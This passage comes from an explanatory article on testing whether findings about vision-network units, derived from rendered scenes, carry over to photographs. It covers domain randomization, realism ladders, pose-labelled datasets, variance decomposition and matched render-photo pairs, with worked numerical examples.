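The most striking result was one of the failures, in which ResNet-50's activations for a dragon were very close to those for a spiky lump that no person would take for a dragon. Beilharz and Wallis write that "spiky blobs look like dragons to ResNet". If the activations had been exactly equal, nothing later in the network could have distinguished the two renders, and no test with photographs could overturn that conclusion. Near-equality supports only the weaker claim that the layer's activations depend little on the difference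 between these two shapes under these conditions.

The layer might still respond differently to photographs of the same two shapes. Suppose one of its units outputs 3 for a photograph of the dragon and 1 for a photograph of the lump. If rendering lowers the unit's input by 3, it outputs 0 for both renders. The offset is the same for both shapes, but it hides the difference between them instead of cancelling out. A program that searches for shapes with matching activations may also find such cases more easily than a researcher who picks shapes in advance.

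Failed searches are also ambiguous, because the network may respond to differences that the program could not remove, or the program may have got stuck before reaching a match that exists. Beilharz and Wallis add that the networks may have done badly on shape because they were not trained on such scenes. Some of the cameras are placed below the object, while ImageNet photographs mostly show objects from above or the side. They suggest training the networks further on renders, which might improve the results but would change the networks under study.

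## Domain randomization and added realism

Comparing two kinds of render doesn't help if one is less like a photograph than the other. Researchers can also change the renders themselves. In *domain randomization*, they vary the materials, lights and backgrounds so widely that a finding is unlikely to depend on any one choice. They can also make the renders look more like photographs.

### From training to probing

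Robotics researchers first used domain randomization to train networks. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to find simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. Their renders were deliberately crude. For each image they randomized the objects' positions, the lamps, the number of distracting objects and, within narrow limits, the camera's position. They gave every surface a random colour, a gradient or a checked pattern. They hoped that if the training images varied enough, the network would handle the real world as one more variation.

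On 480 webcam photographs, the networks located the shapes to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on renders. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Errors on photographs grew considerably when the renders used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of the training renders, the error on photographs with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

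Researchers still use domain randomization. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) used a version called *guided* domain randomization, which draws physically plausible lighting, materials and object positions instead of sampling evenly from wide ranges. They trained object detectors on the renders and tested them on photographs from three industrial collections. The detectors scored 98.7%, 97.9% and 95.1% on a standard measure of precision, which counts a detection as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of the area they cover together.

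These successes depend on training. If a network makes mistakes because a cube has an unfamiliar pattern, training adjusts its weights until the pattern affects its answer less. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* describes unrealistic variation as a way to force a network to learn an object's essential features. In a probing experiment, the network's weights are frozen. Showing the car unit a thousand kinds of paint will not make it less sensitive to paint, nor will it make photographs just one more variation for that unit. It only tests whether a finding about the unit holds when the paint changes.

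### Randomizing a probing experiment

To find out whether the car unit's preference for a view survives such changes, the researcher

1. chooses the viewpoints to compare;
2. draws a random value for every other factor, such as the car model, paint, lights and background;
3. renders the scene from each viewpoint with those values and records the unit's activations;
4. repeats the second and third steps with many new draws;
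5. averages the tuning curves and reports how much the effect of viewpoint varies between draws.

All the viewpoints within a draw should have the same paint, lights and background. Rendering software usually makes this easy, because a number called a seed determines all the random choices. *InstructMove* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, reuses a seed to keep objects in the same places while one other factor changes.

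The table shows invented activations for two units, using front and side views of a car in four materials.

| Material | Unit A, front | Unit A, side | Difference | Unit B, front | Unit B, side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matte paint | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Gloss paint | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Rust | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chrome | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

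Unit A outputs 2 more for the front view than for the side view in every material. The material raises or lowers both activations by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference. If the researcher had drawn a new material for each view, the difference could have ranged from 0 (gloss from the front, rust from the side) to 4 (rust from the front, gloss from the side).

Unit B also prefers the front by 1 on average, but it prefers the side in half of the materials. Viewpoint and material interact, and the average describes none of the four cases. More draws would not solve this, because with 400 materials that followed the same pattern, the average would still be 1 and its standard error only about 0.2, so a preference for the front would look well established. The researcher should therefore report the spread of the differences (a standard deviation of 0 for unit A and 4 for unit B)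 and how often they change sign. The individual results here also suggest that shininess explains the variation, since unit B prefers the front of dull cars and the side of shiny ones.

In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) used randomization to study the classifications of 20 frozen networks, from AlexNet to several transformers, rather than single units. They rendered each object 5,000 times, varying nine properties of the camera, light and background at once. For each network and object, they then fitted equations that use these properties to predict the difference between the correct category's score and the highest score among the other categories. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences in every network, while lighting mattered less. One of their equations includes terms for pairs of properties, which can detect interactions.

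### What randomization cannot settle

The average depends on which materials the researcher includes and how often each is drawn. Unit B's average difference favours the front by 3.4 if 80% of the draws are matte paint or rust, but favours the side by 1.4 if 80% are gloss paint or chrome. Most cars in photographs have glossy paint, so the even mixture in the table may well favour the wrong view.

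The choice of range also affected the study by Galella and colleagues. They checked whether AlexNet, ResNet-50 or the transformer ViT-B/16 could recognise each of their 2,618 objects in at least one render. All three networks failed on the same five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train, which filled very few pixels even at the closest camera distance allowed. When they let the camera move closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five. The ranges also influence which property appears most important, because Galella and colleagues rescaled each property by its spread. Camera distance ran from 1 to 8, and a narrower range would probably have given it a smaller coefficient.

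A second limit is that every draw may differ from photographs in the same way. The renders in *MAPS* vary the background's colour, but they include no other objects and never change an object's surface texture. If a unit responds differently when a car stands on a street among other cars, even 5,000 draws of this kind won't reveal it.

Wide ranges can also take renders further from photographs. A checked car is a severe test, and a finding that fails it may still hold for ordinary cars. For example, unit A might output zero for every checked car because the pattern lowers its input from both views. Averaging in these zeros would make its preference look weaker than it is for the cars likely to appear in photographs. Plausible materials reduce this problem. *InstructMove* gives each object a list of realistic finishes, such as ceramic or brushed metal. A researcher can also use both wide and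 plausible ranges and report the results separately, or check whether the effect of viewpoint changes as the network's activations for the renders get closer to those for photographs.

### Better materials, light and backgrounds

More realistic rendering addresses the appearance gap directly. Most of the evidence about which improvements help comes from studies of training, so it is only a rough guide to what would affect a frozen unit.

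*The Power of Light* (2026) compares detectors trained on renders of industrial parts under 18 combinations of scene, camera position and brightness. In the simplest scenes, light came mostly straight from ceiling lamps. In the most complex, the parts stood inside a virtual factory, where light also bounced off walls, floors and machines. The best results came from combining bounced light with a factory background, so they don't show how much each contributed. The paper's review of earlier work suggests that the effect of lighting varies between tasks. In one study by Hinterstoisser and colleagues, random light colours brought little benefit, while in another, random light colours and blur had the largest effects.

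Somebody probing a unit can make a shiny rendered car look more realistic by surrounding it with an *environment map*, a panoramic image that records how much light arrives from each direction. The car then reflects plausible surroundings, whereas a single lamp in an empty scene would add little more than a bright spot.

Putting an ordinary photograph behind the car is simpler but creates new mismatches. The light on the car may come from a different direction than the light in the photograph, and the background stays still when the camera moves. *AffordSim* (2026), which generates training images for robots, avoids the second problem by building a Gaussian-splatting model of a real place from 10 to 20 photographs. The renderer can then show that place from any camera position.

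*AffordSim* also adds random pixel noise to imitate a camera. Such noise made little difference in Tobin and colleagues' experiments, where the average error on photographs of a single object was 1.3 cm with noise in training and 1.4 cm without it. A frozen unit could still be sensitive to noise, because nobody has trained it to cope with clean renders. The researcher can easily test this by adding noise to renders already shown to the unit, using several noise patterns for each view so that no single pattern affects the curve much.

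### Restyling renders with photographs

*Style transfer*, originally a way to make photographs look like paintings, can also give finished renders the colours and textures of photographs. One common method measures which units in a network tend to be active together for the image that supplies the style. It then adjusts the render until it produces similar patterns in the network, while preserving the arrangement of shapes.

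Salehi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training*, used about 7,000 photographs to restyle 100,000 computer-generated images. This reduced the kernel distance (KID) between the images and ImageNet photographs by about a quarter, from 0.162 to 0.120. A simple classifier using features learned from the restyled images recognised 59.2% of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, compared with 48.5% using features learned from the originals.

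However, the originals were fractals (abstract repeating patterns) rather than renders of scenes. Fractals contain no cars or streets, so much of the remaining distance may come from content. The results therefore don't show how much restyling would help with a rendered car. A lower distance is also weaker evidence of realism if the restyling program and the distance measure use the same network, because the program has already adjusted the images to match photographs in that network. Salehi and colleagues reduced this risk by restyling with a network they had trained on their own 7,000 photographs.

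For probing, the greater danger is that restyling changes the scene factor under study. Araya-Martinez and colleagues warn that unconstrained image generators can distort an object's shape, outline or size. The renderer's label, such as "side view, lamp on the left", may then no longer match the restyled image. Studies of lighting are especially at risk, since a photograph's bright and dark areas can carry over with its style. The program that Richter and colleagues trained on street photographs made car paint glossier, which would spoil a study of how gloss affects a unit.

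Suppose a unit outputs 4 for the front of a rendered car and 2 for the side, and restyling changes these to 4 and 5. Perhaps the original render lacked a reflection that real doors have, and the restyled one is closer to the truth. But the program may equally have painted a bright streak that no real car would show from that angle. The activations alone cannot distinguish these explanations. To reduce the risk, the researcher can

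- restyle all views of a car with the same photograph, then repeat this with other photographs;
- compare the car's outline with the exact outline from the renderer, and discard images where they disagree;
- ask people to judge the viewpoint or light direction from the restyled images alone.

### Photorealistic collections

Researchers who don't want to build their own scenes can use ready-made collections. *PUG* (2023), from Meta, introduces several made with the game engine Unreal. PUG: Animals contains 215,040 renders that cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera directions. PUG: ImageNet covers 151 ImageNet categories and more factors, but it has only 88,328 renders because it varies one factor at a time.

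Researchers cannot identify a unit like unit B from a collection that varies one factor at a time. If matte paint is the standard material, the collection would show the front and side in matte paint (6 and 1) and the front in the other three materials (1, 5 and 0), but never the side of a glossy car. A researcher would therefore conclude that the unit strongly prefers the front. PUG: Animals lets researchers check for such interactions, but only among the five factors it varies.

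*PUG* also measures how consistently a change affects different animals. For nine models that match images with text, it compares how an image's features change when, for example, a penguin or a cat moves from one background to another. A score of 1 means the features change in the same direction for every animal. The average was 0.78 for backgrounds, but only 0.15 for textures and 0.06 for sizes. An effect of texture or size found with one animal may therefore not hold for another, which is a good reason to randomize the object model as well.

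All eleven networks in the comparison classified these photorealistic renders much less accurately than photographs. DINOv2, for example, classified 84.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, but its accuracy on PUG: ImageNet ranged from 6.1% when the light varied to 47.5% when the objects turned about a vertical axis. Unusual poses, backgrounds and lighting would make photographs harder to classify too, so these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from rendering. Given the size of the drop, someone using PUG should still run a realism check on the network under study.

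### Raising realism step by step

A researcher can render the same scene at several levels of realism, keeping the car, viewpoints and camera the same, and check whether the tuning curve stops changing as realism increases. The table gives an invented example for two units. The second column gives the distance between the renders and photographs of similar content, measured in the tested network. The last two columns give each unit's activation for the front view minus its activation for the side view.

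| Version of the scene | Distance to photographs | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte surfaces, one lamp, plain background | 0.20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| With realistic materials | 0.17 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| With light from realistic surroundings | 0.13 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| With a background built from photographs | 0.09 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| With camera blur, noise and compression | 0.08 | 1.9 | −1.3 |

Both units start with the same preference for the front. Unit C's preference weakens at first and then stays near 1.9 as the renders continue to approach photographs, so the remaining difference in realism may have little effect on it. Unit D's preference falls by about 1 at every step and eventually reverses. A researcher who stopped at the second version would misidentify unit D's preferred view, and even at the last version its preference has not stabilized.

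The distance column is needed to interpret a flat curve. If the distance had stayed at 0.20 throughout, unit C's steady values would only show that the changes had brought the renders no closer to photographs. The order of the steps can also mislead. Glossy paint may have little effect until there are surroundings for it to reflect, so a researcher who adds the paint first would credit the surroundings with the whole change. Starting from the most realistic version and removing one feature at a time helps reveal such combinations.

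Ding ran related tests on whole layers. In simple scenes with two spheres, a layer's activations changed in much the same way in every scene as the camera moved around the pair. In PixArt-α, an image generator, this shared pattern accounted for 63% of the variation in scenes that Ding had not used to find it. The figure was 62% when only the light varied between scenes, 61% when only the floor varied, and 52% with varied colours. When shapes, colours, floor and light all varied at once, it fell to roughly a third, about the same as for cylinders or cubes alone.

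In the last version, which used scans of real household objects under realistic light, viewpoint still had a regular effect for each pair of objects, but none of the eight models showed a pattern shared across pairs. Tests that changed one factor at a time would have made the pattern look much more general than it was. The last version introduced new shapes, textures, lighting and rendering methods together, so the series doesn't show which of them removed the shared pattern. Ding didn't test any photographs, so it is unknown whether the results for scanned objects are any closer to what the models do with photographs of real ones.

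## Repeating a render-based analysis on photographs

Even with realistic renders, researchers have to infer how a unit responds to photographs. They can check the inference by repeating the analysis on photographs with known viewing angles. Aubry and Russell did this in 2015 for whole layers of AlexNet, and the photographs supported the direction of their main result but not its size. Researchers can adapt the check to a single unit if they have enough labelled photographs.

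### How much of a layer's variation comes from viewpoint

Aubry and Russell rendered 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets. They ran the renders through three networks: AlexNet; Places, which has the same design as AlexNet but was trained on photographs of scenes; and Oxford's VGG CNN-S. In each network they examined Pool5, which condenses the output of the last convolutional layer, and the fully connected layers FC6 and FC7.

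Each experiment varied the object's style together with one other factor, such as its rotation, its position in the frame or the direction of the light. Every style appeared with every value of the other factor, so averaging could separate the two. Here is an invented example for one unit:

| | Front | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saloon | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Van | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

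The front views average 2 above the overall mean of 4 and the side views 2 below it, so viewpoint contributes a variance of 2² = 4. The saloon also averages 2 above the mean and the van 2 below it, so style contributes another 4. Adding these effects predicts 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 for the front of the saloon, but the unit outputs 9. The four prediction errors are 1, −1, −1 and 1, with a variance of 1. The three variances add up to 9, the variance of the four activations. Viewpoint and style each account for 44% of this total, and the remaining 11% is the *residual*.

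For a whole layer and any number of factors, the formula is

F(θ) = F₁(θ₁) + … + F_N(θ_N) + Δ(θ).

F(θ) is the list of the layer's activations for a scene with factor values θ, minus the average over all scenes. Each F_k(θ_k) is the average of F over the scenes in which factor k has the value θ_k, and Δ is the residual. If every combination of values is equally common, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

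var(F) = var(F₁) + … + var(F_N) + var(Δ).

The share of factor k is var(F_k)/var(F). A layer's variance is the sum of its units' variances, so units with large activations contribute the most.

The residual includes more than interactions. In the example, the residual is not zero even though the two tuning curves have the same shape, with the van's activations a third of the saloon's from both views.

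On renders, the share of viewpoint fell and the share of style rose from Pool5 to FC7 in all three networks. In VGG, for example, viewpoint fell from 21.2% to 12.3% and style rose from 26.4% to 56.2%. Aubry and Russell connect this to the idea that later layers are more invariant to viewpoint. Since these are shares, viewpoint's share could also fall simply because style has a larger effect in the later layers.

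### The same analysis on ETH-80

Ordinary photograph collections don't contain every object from every angle, so the variances would not add up in this way. Aubry and Russell therefore used ETH-80, a collection with 41 views of each of 80 objects, ten in each of eight categories. The table compares AlexNet's shares for renders and photographs. For renders, the "viewpoint" share is an average over experiments on rotation, position and size.

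| Images | Source of variation | Pool5 | FC6 | FC7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renders | Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Renders | Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Renders | Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| Photographs | Rotation | 35.4% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| Photographs | Style | 21.6% | 27.7% | 30.5% |
| Photographs | Residual | 43.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

Each source of variation changes in the same direction on photographs as on renders, but the changes are smaller. Style's share rises by 21 percentage points on renders and 9 on photographs, while viewpoint's share falls by 11 points on renders and 6 on photographs. Aubry and Russell say that their high-level conclusions hold for the ETH-80 photographs but that the differences are less obvious.

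Some more specific conclusions change. On renders, style accounts for three times as much of FC7's variation as viewpoint, but on photographs the two are almost equal. At Pool5, style accounts for slightly more variation than viewpoint on renders and much less on photographs.

Rendering may have caused some of this, but the two sets differ in other ways. The render figures combine rotation with position and size, whereas the ETH-80 figures cover only rotation. The categories also differ, and the views were not chosen to match.

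Using only ten objects also inflates the viewpoint share, because the peculiarities of individual objects don't fully average out and some of what remains is counted as viewpoint. If the shares on renders were the true ones, the viewpoint share measured with ten random objects would be about 32% instead of 26.4% at Pool5, and about 20% instead of 15.6% at FC7. That would account for more than half of the gap at Pool5 and about a third of it at FC7, without any effect of rendering.

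Even identical shares of variance in renders and photographs would not show that units have the same tuning. A unit could prefer front views in renders and side views in photographs, with viewpoint contributing the same variance in both. Because the analysis combines thousands of units, it could also miss a unit whose preference both reverses and changes in strength.

The check on ETH-80 covered only AlexNet and rotation. On renders, Aubry and Russell found that background colour had a larger share in the Places network than in AlexNet (35.1% against 14.4% at FC7), but they did not test this on photographs.

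### Matching photographs of chairs to renders

In another test, Aubry and Russell searched for the render most similar to each of 1,000 photographs of chairs. The candidates were renders of the 1,261 chair models, each shown from 36 directions around the chair and at four heights. To measure similarity, they compressed each image's activations to 1,000 numbers, multiplied the photograph's numbers by the render's corresponding numbers, and added up the products.

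The best match had a viewpoint within 20° of the photograph's for 60% of the images with Pool5, 39% with FC6 and 26% with FC7. Picking a horizontal angle at random would succeed about 11% of the time, although always guessing a common view might do better. For the images with the right viewpoint at Pool5, people compared the styles of the chairs. They agreed that the match was fair in 75% of cases and exact in 18%.

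The activations for renders and photographs are similar enough that matching them finds a chair's orientation fairly often. But the test only identifies the closest render, which could still be far from the photograph. If rendering added the same amount to a unit's activation for every render, all the similarity scores for a given photograph would change equally and the best match would stay the same.

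A correct match is also possible when some units respond differently. The invented example below has three units:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render, side | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Render, front | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Photograph, side | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph, front | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The side photograph scores 16 with the side render and 0 with the front render. The front photograph scores 9 with the side render and 16 with the front render. Each photograph therefore scores highest with the render of the same view, but unit 3 responds more strongly to the side view in renders and to the front view in photographs.

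Aubry and Russell note that the lower accuracy in later layers is consistent with their finding that these layers represent orientation less well. Accuracy would also be lower if renders and photographs differed more in those layers. Matching photographs to other photographs would help distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy would then fall only if the layers had lost information about orientation.

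### A looser comparison with newer networks

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared nine newer models, including CLIP and DINOv2, by measuring how much each model's features change between neighbouring views of an object. They did not separate the variance into shares. They used product images from the ABO collection, which they describe as renderings, and frames from videos that people had taken of real objects (CO3D).

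Features change sharply near some views, including *accidental* views, where the camera's position hides an object's three-dimensional structure, as when a painting is seen from its edge. CLIP named the object correctly in 40.2% of ABO images from stable views but only 0.8% of those from accidental views. On CO3D, the figures were 78.6% and 48.4%. The effect again has the same direction in both collections but a very different size, though the collections also differ in their categories and backgrounds. Like Aubry and Russell, Michalkiewicz and colleagues studied whole sets of features, so their results don't show whether any single unit keeps its tuning.

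### Photographs with known viewing angles

To test the car unit, a researcher needs photographs labelled with the direction from which the camera faced the object. *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs* (Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2015) used two such datasets to study viewpoint in AlexNet. The RGB-D dataset shows objects on a turntable, recorded from many angles. PASCAL3D+ contains ordinary photographs to which annotators added viewpoint labels, usually with only one view of each object.

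Larger collections have appeared since. For *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), 30 annotators labeled the poses of objects in ImageNet photographs. *Every9D-22M* (2026) uses frames from real videos. A program generated most of its poses, which were then approved.

| Collection | Objects | Views of each object |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-80 | 80 in 8 categories | 41 |
| RGB-D | 300 in 51 categories | Many, from three heights |
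| PASCAL3D+ | Thousands in 12 categories | Usually one |
| ImageNet3D | More than 86,000 in 200 categories | Usually one |
| *Every9D-22M* | 114,000 in 960 categories | About 200 on average |

With several views of each object, the researcher can subtract the activation for the front of a car from the activation for the side of the same car. This difference comes closest to D(photo), the quantity in the claim about photographs. But turntable collections, which provide such views, contain only small objects in plain settings and few examples of each kind. If the difference between side and front has a standard deviation of 2 from car to car, the average over ten cars has a standard error of about 0.6. Collections of ordinary photographs have more objects and more natural scenes, but their side and front views show different cars.

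Some pose labels carry little information because the object is symmetric. A table looks the same from the front and the back, and a plain bottle looks the same from all sides. Ma and colleagues labelled such objects by convention, giving every bottle a horizontal angle of zero, so a tuning curve over horizontal angle would be meaningless for bottles. Bakry and colleagues kept only 34 of the 51 RGB-D categories, because objects such as a plain ball have no distinct poses.

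Annotators also make mistakes. When Ma and colleagues showed people the ImageNet3D labels next to those of an older collection, ObjectNet3D, people preferred the ImageNet3D labels for 73% of the images. Labels can agree very well when directions are grouped into broad categories. *Ultimate3D* (2026) sorted the ImageNet3D labels into eight horizontal directions and compared them with the PASCAL3D+ labels for 1,109 images that appear in both collections. They agreed for 97.5% of the images. This supports a tuning curve with eight points, but not one with a point every five degrees.

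Labelling photographs with a program is riskier. *Orient Anything* (2024) introduces a program, trained on two million renders, that estimates an object's orientation. If the program makes more mistakes on shiny cars because they looked different in its training renders, the domain gap will affect the labels the researcher is using to test for that gap.

### Drawing the car unit's curve

The researcher could test the car unit as follows:

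1. Select photographs with one clearly visible car, leaving out the ones that first suggested that the unit prefers side views.
2. Sort them into eight viewing directions, each covering 45°.
3. Within each direction, sort them again by type of car and background.
4. Average the activations in each of these small groups, then average the groups with the same weights for every direction.
5. Average the renders over the same directions and camera heights, and compare the two curves.

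The fourth step removes the false preference in the earlier example, where a unit's average was higher for side views only because more of them had plain backgrounds. When both backgrounds get equal weight, that unit's average is 3 for both views.

Balancing works only for properties that somebody has labelled. ImageNet3D has labels for how visible each object is and whether the scene is crowded with similar objects, but the researcher would have to label most other aspects of the background. Having few photographs of the rarest combinations also makes the whole curve less precise. *Ultimate3D* reports that real photographs are strongly biased towards frontal views at eye level, so a large collection may still contain few cars seen from behind and above.

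Aubry and Russell's renders for the rotation experiment all came from 10° above the horizontal, whereas the RGB-D cameras were 30°, 45° and 60° above it. Without new renders from those heights, a researcher comparing renders with photographs could mistake an effect of camera height for an effect of rendering.

The method also works for newer networks. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) has already sorted photographs of 15 kinds of object into seven viewing angles to test models such as DINOv3. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate an object's viewpoint from all the features in a model's output. The estimate was within 30° of the true viewpoint for 56.3% of photographs with DINOv2 and 39.7% with CLIP. This shows that the features carry information about viewpoint in photographs, but not how that information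 is spread over the units.

### Comparing two halves of the photographs

The curves from renders and photographs will never agree perfectly, partly because the photographs in each direction are a limited and varied sample. To find out how much disagreement to expect, the researcher can split the photographs into two random halves, draw a curve from each half and calculate the correlation between them. Photographs of the same car should go into the same half. Repeating this with many splits and averaging the correlations gives a more stable figure.

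Suppose the correlation between the two halves averages 0.6. The curve from renders can be much less noisy, since the researcher can make as many renders as they like. If it had no noise and the same shape as the true curve for photographs, its correlation with each half would be about √0.6, or 0.77. A measured correlation of 0.75 would then be about as high as anyone could expect, while 0.3 would suggest that the curves have different shapes.

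If the halves barely correlate, the comparison is uninformative. There may be too few photographs, or viewpoint may have little effect on the unit in photographs. More photographs would help distinguish these cases, because the correlation should rise if the unit has a real viewpoint preference.

The curve can be wrong even if the two halves correlate highly. If side views in the collection have plain backgrounds more often than other views, both halves will contain the same bias and show the same false peak. Comparing two collections is a stronger test, but only if they are independent. PASCAL3D+ and ImageNet3D share some images, and both draw on ImageNet, which was also used to train many of the networks under study.

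Correlation also ignores differences in offset and gain. A curve with activations from 1 to 5 and one from 1 to 2 can have a correlation of 1. The researcher should therefore also compare the size of the difference in activation between side and front views. If that difference is 3.0 for renders and 1.2 for photographs, with a standard error of 0.3, the unit responds more strongly to side views in both, but the renders exaggerate the difference.

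### Photographs from the whole range of activations

A tuning curve for cars shows how a unit responds to cars, but the unit may also respond to things the researcher never thought to render. To find them, researchers often look at the few photographs that activate the unit most. In the study of white shapes in AlexNet, this was enough to correct some mistaken descriptions of units, but the top few photographs leave out nearly everything a unit does.

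Suppose a unit outputs 10 for 1% of photographs, 1 for another 20%, and zero for the rest. The strong activations contribute 0.1 to its average output and the weak ones contribute 0.2. Someone who looks only at the top 1% of photographs therefore sees the images that produce only a third of the unit's total output.

Experiments with people confirm that a unit's top images reveal only part of its behavior. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs that gave a channel in InceptionV1 very high or very low activations, then asked which of two new photographs activated it more. Participants were right 92% of the time, but the new photographs were also extreme cases. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran a similar test on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP.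 Accuracy dropped sharply when they took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and it was lower still for the 95th and 85th percentiles.

*Curve detectors*, the 2020 article on InceptionV1, describes a more thorough check of one unit, 3b:379. The researchers grouped image patches from ImageNet by the unit's input before the threshold, in steps of 100, and drew the same number at random from each group. Without seeing the activations, one of them then sorted more than 800 patches by hand into curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves turned by more than 45°, and patches without a curve.

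The highest activations came from clear curves and the weak ones mostly from flawed curves, such as those that were too flat. Inputs near zero tended to come from straight lines, and the most negative ones from curves in the wrong orientation. One would expect this gradual change from a unit that responds to curves of a particular orientation. It would be harder to explain if the unit responded to clocks, which were common among the top images.

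Strong activations were very rare, since the unit was active for only 11% of patches and usually weakly. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. To support the first explanation, they visualized the previous layer's contributions, which showed faint curves in many patches that had been labelled as having none. That evidence is somewhat circular, because it uses the network itself to determine whether a curve is there. A second person labelling the same patches would have provided an independent check.

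The check was also better evidence of what activates the unit than of whether curves reliably activate it. Most of the patches labelled as curves seemed to produce little or no activation, which the researchers attribute partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They therefore drew artificial curves with exactly known orientation and radius.

A unit can also respond to several unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that some units in the network can be broken down into combinations of simpler features, including curve features that had not been found by looking at single units. If the car unit responds strongly to cars and weakly to something else, the second response may appear only in the middle of the unit's activation range.

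For the car unit, the researcher could sample photographs from every level of activation in the same way and have people label them without knowing the activations. The labels might show that an accurate tuning curve gives an incomplete picture of the unit. Suppose the unit prefers side views of cars in both renders and photographs, but cars account for only 15% of its average output and bicycles account for 60%. It would then be wrong to call the unit a detector for the sides of cars, and the researcher might next test whether it responds to two wheels in a row.

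## Photographing the scenes that were rendered

Photographs with pose labels usually show different cars, streets and lighting than the renders do, so the two tuning curves may differ because of the scenes rather than the rendering. Researchers can avoid this problem with *matched pairs*, each a render and a photograph of the same scene from the same viewpoint. If a unit still responds differently to the two images, the cause is either the appearance gap or an error in the matching.

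Researchers can start with photographs and rebuild the scenes in a renderer, as Virtual KITTI did with streets. They can also start with renders, set up the same scenes with real objects and photograph them, which lets them check the exact renders on which a conclusion depends.

### The physical test of 3DB

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, started with renders. Their program renders objects in many poses and surroundings to find out when a classifier fails. To see whether the same failures occur with photographs, they tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet:

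1. They set up a studio and built a 3D model of it, copying the shapes and materials from reference pictures and the light with an environment map.
2. They collected real objects that already had 3D models, then bought others and scanned them.
3. They rendered the objects in the virtual studio in many positions and orientations, and ran the classifier on the renders.
4. For each object, they picked five renders that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong.
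5. They placed the real object in the studio as in each render and photographed it with a handheld iPhone. An app laid the render, or just its edges, over the live camera picture to help them line everything up.

In 85% of the pairs, the classifier was either right on both images or wrong on both.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Suppose the result for a render had nothing to do with the result for its photograph, and the classifier was right on 70% of the photographs. Since it was right on half the renders by design, it would be right on both images in 35% of pairs and wrong on both in 15%, for a total of 50%. Any other accuracy on the photographs gives the same total. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

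κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses the same formula to measure whether two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, make mistakes on the same images.

The kappa of 0.70 depends on the even split between right and wrong renders. If the classifier were right on 90% of the renders, and the photographs still agreed 85% of the time in both groups, kappa would be only 0.46. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) also warns that kappa is not fully independent of the classifiers' accuracy.

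Agreement was more reliable for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metallic ones such as the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise textures might help, but say this needs a fuller study. Each object's score is also noisy because it is based on only ten pairs. If the true rate of agreement were 85% for every object, nearly one object in five would have agreement on seven pairs or fewer.

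The researchers had adjusted the textures by hand to make them look more realistic, for example by changing how rough or reflective a surface was. Scans made from photographs cannot record how metallic a surface is, and they tend to store reflections as part of the object's colour. The 85% therefore applies only to hand-corrected renders, and unedited scans might do worse.

The test also covers only the classifier's final predictions. Suppose the output units for "mug" and "bucket" have activations of 8 and 5 for a photograph, but 3 and 2 for its render. The classifier predicts "mug" both times, although the mug unit's activation is less than half as high for the render. Two wrong predictions count as agreement even if one is "bucket" and the other is "pill bottle".

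### How often two photographs disagree

The classifier's results differed in 15% of the pairs, but they can also differ between two photographs of the same scene. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart without touching the phone. MobileNetV2 labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

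They also mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and photographed the same pictures with all of them. For 14–17% of the pictures, the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Its answers differed much less often between photographs of the same picture from the same phone.

Another of their experiments is easier to compare with 3DB because it involves only two versions of each image. They converted the same raw camera files with ImageMagick and with Adobe Photoshop. The network was right on one version and wrong on the other for 14.11% of the files. Its accuracy was 54.75% with one program and 49.96% with the other, so chance agreement is again about 50%, and kappa is about 0.72.

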